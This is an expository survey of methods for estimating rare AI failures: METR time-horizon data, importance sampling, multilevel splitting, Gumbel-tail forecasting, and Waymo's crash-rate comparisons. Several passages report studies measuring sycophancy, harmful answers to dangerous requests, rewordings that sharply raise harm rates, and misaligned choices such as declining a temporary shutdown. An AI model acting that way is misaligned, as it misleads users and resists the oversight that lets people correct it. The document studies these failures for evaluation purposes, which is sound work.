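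Results from real work support the criticism of the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months before October, gives a success rate of about 66% at four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites such data as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's and METR's results involve different models, tasks and ways of judging success, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

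OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. A self-model based on task length alone would miss these differences. In its March note, METR likewise calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for an AI model, and ranks this and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty.

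METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

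Longer tasks should produce the failures that METR needs to put an upper bound on the strongest models' time horizons, but they are harder to time. Nguyen and Fithian note that experts' estimates already supplied the lengths of 29% of the tasks in the earlier set, and few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it. Graders may also disagree about whether an attempt at open-ended work succeeded, which makes their error rates hard to establish. Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising steadily with length beyond the range METR had tested. If it levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a large increase in a model's horizon could reflect only a small gain in ability.

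## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Harder tasks give an evaluator more failures, but they don't show how often a system makes a rare mistake in its everyday work. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong table once in 10,000 runs of a routine database migration. Ten test runs will almost certainly all succeed, yet a company that runs the migration 1,000 times a day should expect to lose a table about every ten days. An accurate self-model would give this task a success probability of 99.99%. An evaluator needs a huge number of runs, or a way to make the failure happen more often, to distinguish that from 99.9% or 99.999%.

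### The cost of plain sampling

Let p be the chance that the system fails on one particular input, and let n be the number of independent runs. The number of failures averages np, and when p is small its standard deviation is about √(np). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

relative error ≈ √(np)/np = 1/√(np)

The relative error in the estimated failure rate depends only on how many failures the evaluator expects to see. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 expected failures, which means a million runs if the system fails once in 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. With only 10,000 runs, the evaluator expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound three times the true rate.

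Even billions of runs can be too few to estimate the probability of a rare event by direct sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which began this line of work, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities for their benchmark. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in that many runs, which leaves a relative error of 48%.

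### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered version of the system that fails often, then reweights them to recover the original failure rate. Let f(z) be the probability that the original system produces the output z, and let g(z) be the probability that the altered version does. The original failure rate is the sum of f(z) over every output that counts as a failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(z) leaves the sum unchanged:

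p = Σ f(z) = Σ g(z) × f(z)/g(z), summing over failures

The last expression is an average over the altered version's outputs, in which each failure counts as f(z)/g(z) and each success counts as zero. An evaluator can therefore draw n outputs from the altered version, add up f(z)/g(z) for the failures and divide by n. The result equals p on average, as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can. Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to each word they write, and multiplying those probabilities gives f(z) and g(z).

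Suppose the migration agent can fail by deleting the wrong table or by overwriting the backup, and each happens once in 20,000 runs. The total failure rate is one in 10,000. An altered version makes each mistake in 10% of its runs, so every failure has a weight of 0.00005/0.1 = 0.0005. In 500 runs it fails about 100 times, and the estimate is

100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001

The relative error is about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million runs to match that. King and Zeng's correction for oversampled failures is similar, but it applies the same factor to every failure, while importance sampling weights each output separately. Accelerated driving tests also use importance sampling.

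The ideal altered version would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Then g(z) would equal f(z)/p, every weight would be p, and a single run would give p. Nobody can build this version without already knowing p, so evaluators look for one that fails often while keeping roughly the same mix of failures.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to two common faults, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). For each fault they used 20 harmless but leading questions. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist, and another invited the model to agree that nine-to-five schedules are outdated. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from a version of each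 that had been made more likely to fail. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50.

The researchers drew 10,000 plain samples per question as a reference. At every sample size they tried, importance sampling came at least as close to this reference as plain sampling did. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault. In a separate test with 313 requests that a model should refuse, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

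The reference is too noisy to confirm the accuracy of the rarest estimates, because 10,000 plain samples have a relative error of 100% when the true rate is one in 10,000. In the test with 313 requests, the researchers also left out requests where the plain samples contained no failure. Among requests with a true rate of one in 10,000, the remaining references would be 58% too high on average. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods agree to within this noise, but not that 500 samples give an error of 10%. A million plain samples on each of a handful of questions would be enough to check that figure. The noise also limits how large a reduction in samples the experiment could show, because a comparison with 10,000 samples can't show a thousandfold reduction.

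The same paper shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when giving their most likely answer. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Phi-4's rate rose from 1% to 27%.

### Failures that the altered version misses

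Importance sampling is least reliable when the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the altered migration agent deletes the wrong table in 20% of its runs but overwrites the backup in only one run in 10,000. A deletion has a weight of 0.00025 and an overwritten backup has a weight of 0.5. In 500 runs there will be about 100 deletions, which contribute 100 × 0.00025/500 = 0.00005 to the estimate. There is a 95% chance that no backup is overwritten, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. The evaluator is unlikely to notice the error, because 100 failures with equal weights look like a precise measurement. In most of the remaining cases, one overwritten backup adds 0.5/500 = 0.001 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually does the exercise once.

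If the altered version never overwrites the backup, more samples from it won't help estimate how often the original model does. Angell and colleagues can prevent this by blending the original model's word probabilities into the altered version's, which keeps every output the original can produce possible. Some outputs could still be extremely unlikely. If the original model supplies 90% of the blend at each word, a 100-word answer could be almost 38,000 times less likely than it is from the original.

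It is safer to draw some complete answers from the original model. If half the answers come from the original model and the weights account for this mix, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate is at worst about as accurate as plain sampling with half as many runs. An evaluator can also compare the altered version's failures with those in real logs. Any kind of failure that appears only in the logs is evidence that the estimate is too low.

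Grading errors become more serious too. In the first migration example, the altered version succeeds in 80% of its runs, so an ordinary successful output has an average weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the grader wrongly fails one of them in 500 runs, that error adds 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, or 25 times the true failure rate. Someone should therefore check by hand every failure with an unusually large weight, which takes little time because there will be few of them.

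Long tasks are harder still because an output's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose the weights at different steps are independent and the average square of each is 1.1. After 50 steps, the average square of the product is 117, so 500 samples give only about as much information as four unweighted ones. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations of several turns, but they tested it only on single answers by models that don't reason at length. Their method also needs access to the model's parameters, which most outside evaluators of commercial systems don't have.

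### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require an altered system, but it does need a score for how close each run came to failing. Take a nightly job that crashes if the disk fills up, and let the score be the highest level of disk use during the run. The chance of a crash is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(100% full) = P(70% full) × P(80% full, given 70%) × P(90% full, given 80%) × P(100% full, given 90%)

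Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million, and the evaluator chooses six levels so that one run in ten passes from each level to the next. The evaluator starts with 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The evaluator then changes the copies at random so that they differ from one another. These changes must keep each run above the level it has reached and preserve the relative frequencies with which such runs occur in ordinary operation. The evaluator repeats this at every level and multiplies the six shares of runs that passed to estimate the chance of failure.

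Each share has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%, so the product of the six shares has a relative error of √6 × 9.5%, or 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 18 million for the same precision. The calculation assumes that the copies become independent, which is hard to achieve in practice.

Parulekar and Liu applied the method to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The rare event is that a small language model, given a random input, ranks one particular word (or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The score is the margin between that word and its strongest rival, and the event occurs when it reaches zero. Small random changes are difficult to make in text because replacing one word can change the score a lot, so they change the activations in the model's last layer instead. They fit a distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs,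 then move 2,000 points within that distribution, keeping the 40% with the highest scores at each level. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

The comparison included three of Wu and Hilton's methods. Two search for inputs that trigger the word and reweight the results by importance sampling. They often find no such input and return exactly zero. The third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pairing, so that n observations become n². QLD treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate the rarest events.

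#### A scoring rule for tiny probabilities

The usual measures can't rank these methods fairly. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, almost ignores the rarest events, because a tenfold overestimate of one in a billion costs 100 million times less than a tenfold overestimate of one in 100,000. Squaring the difference between logarithms fixes that problem but gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

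loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrating from p to q

The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same whether p is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative cost of overestimates and underestimates. An optional extra factor gives more weight to the rarest events. If α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, the formula simplifies to

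loss = 2(√(q/p) + √(p/q) − 2)

A tenfold error then gives a loss of 2.96, whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. With α = 2, the loss is 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. At the value of ε that Parulekar and Liu used with α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000.

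The experiments covered 256 target words on each of eight kinds of random input, for models with one, two and four layers. The table gives the average losses.

| Model | α | Input search (better of two) | QLD | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
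| 4 layers | 2 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting has the lowest loss when both kinds of error are penalized equally, and QLD has the lowest when underestimates are penalized more, because its estimates are usually too high. Neither is very accurate. The best loss in the top half of the table is about 17, which is what an estimator would get if it were wrong by a factor of 110 on every word. A few very bad estimates dominate these averages, so many individual estimates were much better than that. Splitting nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model because of one of the eight kinds of input, on which Splitting's loss was 273.

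The value of α also affects which estimate an honest but uncertain forecaster should give. Parulekar and Liu argue that their averaged loss rewards honesty because the factor in front doesn't depend on the estimate. This holds only if the forecaster knows p. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in a million. The average is about one in 20,000, which an overseer would multiply by the number of runs to predict the number of failures. With α = 1.5, however, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is one in 100,000, because the factor p^(−0.5) gives more weight to the smaller value. With α = 2 the factor is 1, so the average minimizes expected loss. The α = 2 version is therefore better suited to a self-model, and QLD beat splitting under it.

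Splitting's estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted distribution. On the hardest kind of input, Parulekar and Liu tried distributions with different tails on 12 target words. One of the 12 estimates was at least a thousand times too low with the tails they normally use, compared with 11 when they used the much thinner tails of a normal distribution. The method extrapolates from ordinary activations to extreme ones, and 65,536 ordinary activations contain little information about how quickly the tail falls away. It also takes about 400 seconds per target word on the two-layer model, while QLD takes just over one second.

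None of these experiments resembles an agent at work. The inputs are strings of unrelated words, the event is a single next word, and the largest model has four layers. To use splitting on an agent, an evaluator would need a score that rises before the agent fails. Disk use is such a score, but when an agent suddenly misreads an instruction, no score may rise beforehand. Splitting would then have no intermediate levels to use and would be no better than plain sampling.

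### Small changes in wording

A precise failure rate for one input may be a poor guide to the rate for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models they tested. The rewordings often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked 100 of the requests by sampling answers directly. In 100 samples per prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings.

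A self-model therefore has to cover the whole range of inputs that the system will receive. If F(τ) is the share of inputs with a failure probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, about 2,300 inputs, and successfully predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. If 3 of the 2,300 had a failure probability above 10%, for example, the formula would give a 73% chance of finding at least one such input among 1,000 new ones. The test was fairly easy, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula can't predict failure probabilities higher than the highest one in the evaluation. For any τ above that, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however many inputs the system receives.

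### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the highest value with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each input's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a straight line on this scale never gives a probability above 100%.

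Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large number of independent values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location and β the spread. For high scores the inner exponential is small, and 1 − exp(−x) is then close to x. This gives

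S(ψ) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score therefore falls in a straight line as the score rises. In an evaluation with 1,000 inputs, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score, 2/1,000 at the second highest and so on. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary regression. To find the score that one input in n will exceed, they set S equal to 1/n:

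ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The published formula has the wrong sign in front of b.) In terms of probabilities, −ln p is proportional to n^(−β), so every tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

#### A worked extrapolation

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 inputs, the highest failure probability is 10^(−4) and the tenth highest is 10^(−6). For simplicity, this example draws the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. One input in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−4), and one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−6). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two thirds, and the method assumes that it is multiplied by two thirds again with every further tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

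| Share of inputs | Exponent | Failure probability exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The formula gives the same result, with a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Among 100,000 inputs, the worst one should have a failure probability of about 1.7%. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the inputs along the line gives a chance of about 12% that the system fails at least once. No input in the evaluation had a failure probability above 0.01%, and running each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

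The slope of a line fitted to only ten scores is very uncertain. In this kind of regression, its standard error is roughly √(2/10), or 45% of its value. If the line still passes through the highest observed score, changing the slope by one standard error moves the forecast for 100,000 inputs from 1.7% to either 0.5% or 12%. Jones and colleagues give single forecasts without intervals and leave uncertainty estimates for later work.

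#### Forecast errors

One set of tests concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. Under each prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown for updates. A prompt's failure probability was the probability the model gave to the misaligned option. The researchers used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

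The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. A forecast is most useful when no prompt in the evaluation has yet pushed the model past 50%. In those cases the method's advantage was smaller, with an error of 14 points against the baseline's 18. On results averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

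The other tests used requests for dangerous information. The next table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the estimate was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Highest probability of a specified harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
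| Share of requests above a set probability of a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

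Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single pass through the model gives it exactly. But a model could express the same harmful content in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a smaller test. They sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers 100 to 500 times per request and searched them for a key term. The average error for the highest probability fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This test covered only 10,000 requests, and its failures were much more common. Five hundred samples are too few to measure a probability of one in 10,000, so for rarer failures an evaluator would have to combine the two approaches and estimate each input's failure probability by importance sampling. At 500 samples per input, 1,000 inputs would need half a million samples, compared with a billion at a million plain samples per input.

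Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts help an evaluator with a fixed budget search for the input most likely to make a model fail. The evaluator can generate many candidates with a cheaper model or fewer with a better one. Following the forecasts led to the right choice in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was right more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, following the forecasts was right in 79% of cases.

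### Different inputs and new kinds of failure

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that inputs in real use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool, and they say they didn't study changes in the distribution. People who want a model to misbehave will change their requests once they see which ones work, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. Since harmless rewording can raise a failure probability from less than one in a million to 19%, even a small change in phrasing could make the forecast wrong. A developer can reduce the problem by taking test inputs from recent real use, which also shows how quickly the mix of requests is changing.

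The method can fail even when the distribution stays the same, because it assumes that the ten highest sampled scores belong to the same tail as any higher scores that later inputs produce. Suppose that one input in 20,000 contains a rare file format on which the system fails half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of containing no such file. If it contains none, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the method still forecasts a 12% chance of any failure in 100,000 inputs. But the system will receive about five of these files and fail on two or three of them, so the chance of at least one failure is over 90%. Checking how well the line fits the ten scores can't reveal this error, because none of those scores comes from an input with the rare format.

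Longer extrapolations leave more room for such surprises. The tests went up to about a thousand times as many inputs as in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues suggest that billions would need "only slightly more extrapolation," which is true of the distance along the line. In the worked example, the line predicts a failure probability of 45% for the worst of a billion inputs. But those inputs could include thousands of a kind that makes up one in 100,000, and a 1,000-input evaluation would miss that kind 99% of the time.

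The forecast can also be too high, because the scores may stop rising if something in the system, such as a filter that blocks most failures, limits how bad any input can be. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, and they suggest testing the other two extreme-value distributions for each forecast. They also propose using the method to monitor a system after release. The developer would refit the line as new inputs arrived, so a rare file format would begin to affect the forecast once the first such file was scored.

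## Bounding the crash rate of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI system for comparing rare failures with the amount of work done. California has required companies testing them to report crashes since 2014, and a federal order has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. Driving doesn't divide into separate attempts, so analysts use an exposure-based rate, crashes per mile. This rate can be converted to a success probability. For example, a car that kills someone once in 100 million miles has a 99.999999% chance of completing any one mile without a death.

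### The 275-million-mile figure

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. Their benchmark was the American fatality rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With miles in place of attempts, the rule of three gives the distance that the fleet must drive without a death to show this with 95% confidence:

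n ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would meet the same standard for injuries.

By the same method, one death raises the distance the fleet has to drive to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

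It is harder still to show a small improvement, because the data must separate two similar rates. If the fleet's true rate is λ and the human rate is H, the distance is roughly

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing if its improvement is real. Showing a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. A very large improvement takes far fewer miles to show. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have an 87% chance of recording two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate.

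Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It drove most of those miles as a taxi service, so it gathered most of the evidence after its cars had begun carrying passengers.

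### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo carried out the study and uses the same methods to update its public figures. The updated results for all 271.3 million miles are below. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals treat the human rate as known exactly.

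| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

To estimate human crash rates, Waymo uses mileage and police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the 32% that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

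The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint covering about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a driverless car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot used to count as one, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 crashes met this standard.

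| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall rate is 68% below the human rate, with a narrow interval. Estimates become much less precise when the crashes are divided into categories. The row for cyclists has only three crashes, which are compatible with anything from 62% fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many. Waymo's longer record is more informative about cyclists, with 9 injury crashes involving them compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts.

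The judgments about police reports are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Police had some involvement in 16% of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues classed as too minor to report. If 16% of Waymo's 308 driverless incidents in that class should have been counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human one.

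Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead pooled driverless crashes from all companies and compared their mix of types with that of human crashes, using a language model to classify the reports. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash often, and it mostly reflects Waymo, which accounted for 79% of the driverless incidents.

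### Criticisms of the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Jang estimated the size of this effect from the share of fairly severe crashes that injured someone. That share was 66% for human drivers and 28% for driverless cars, but 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. The estimate is rough because it rests on 167 driverless crashes and because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

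Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement, though the reduction in injury crashes would probably be smaller than 82% if every car carried a passenger.

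The choice of human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, since its count includes injuries that a human driver might never have reported. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, but how much lower depends heavily on which streets the human drivers were using.

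Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they compare Waymo with the driving that people actually do. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 33% chance of recording none. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

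Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, but its three crashes with a serious injury or death include any fatal crash with a confirmed police report. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the upper bound is 2.9, which is above the human rate. Waymo's cars also keep mostly to slower streets, where human drivers would be expected to have fewer than six fatal crashes over the same distance, so the true comparison is less favourable to Waymo than this one.

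The record also combines miles from every version of Waymo's software. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, and splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. But if an update last month had doubled the fatality rate, the combined total would hardly have changed.

### Near misses and minor crashes

A developer that wants to check an update within weeks needs to count events that happen more often than crashes, usually hard braking and near misses. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006), which fitted ordinary American cars with cameras and sensors, recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. A car's computer can log much milder events, such as every time another vehicle comes within two seconds of hitting the car.

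Suppose a car has 2 crashes and 500 near misses per million miles, and an update reduces both by 20%. The developer would have to drive each version about 140 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in crashes. Detecting the fall in near misses would take about 560,000 miles per version, or 1/250 as many.

That saving depends on the link between the two events:

crashes per mile = near misses per mile × chance that a near miss becomes a crash

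If the update leaves the second factor unchanged, near misses predict crashes very well. But an update that makes the car brake later could reduce hard braking and increase crashes. An update that makes it brake earlier could prevent collisions with vehicles ahead but cause more collisions from behind. This matters for Waymo because its advantage is smallest in crashes where its car is rear-ended. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes.

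The developer can estimate the second factor only from crashes. With four crashes, the estimate has a relative error of about 50%, and millions of near misses won't reduce that error. Near misses are therefore better for comparing two versions of a car than for estimating the crash rate of either one.

Waymo's figures can be used to test a similar link, between injury crashes and serious ones. In Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, 5.7% of injury crashes are serious or fatal. Applying that share to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the human ratio doesn't apply to Waymo's cars. Using it here overestimates the danger, but it would underestimate the danger of a system that had few minor crashes and an unusually high share of deadly ones.

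The lesser event must also mean the same thing for human and automated drivers. Jang found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Automated cars are usually the ones being hit while stationary, so damage alone can't explain the difference. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight, so an analyst who used towing as a sign of a severe crash would be measuring the companies' recovery policy.

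### Staging dangerous situations

Developers can also focus testing on the rare moments when a crash is possible. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the driverless car fails to avoid it one time in 50. It would then crash this way once every 5 million miles. Ten thousand staged cut-ins would produce about 200 crashes, enough to estimate the failure rate per cut-in with a relative error of 7%. Ordinary driving would take a billion miles to produce as many crashes.

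In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues automated the search for such moments by training the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres when a crash was most likely to result. They trained these cars only on the critical moments, because most moments in traffic contain nothing useful for learning this. They then reweighted the results to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. They tried the method on test tracks with a real car that reacted to simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

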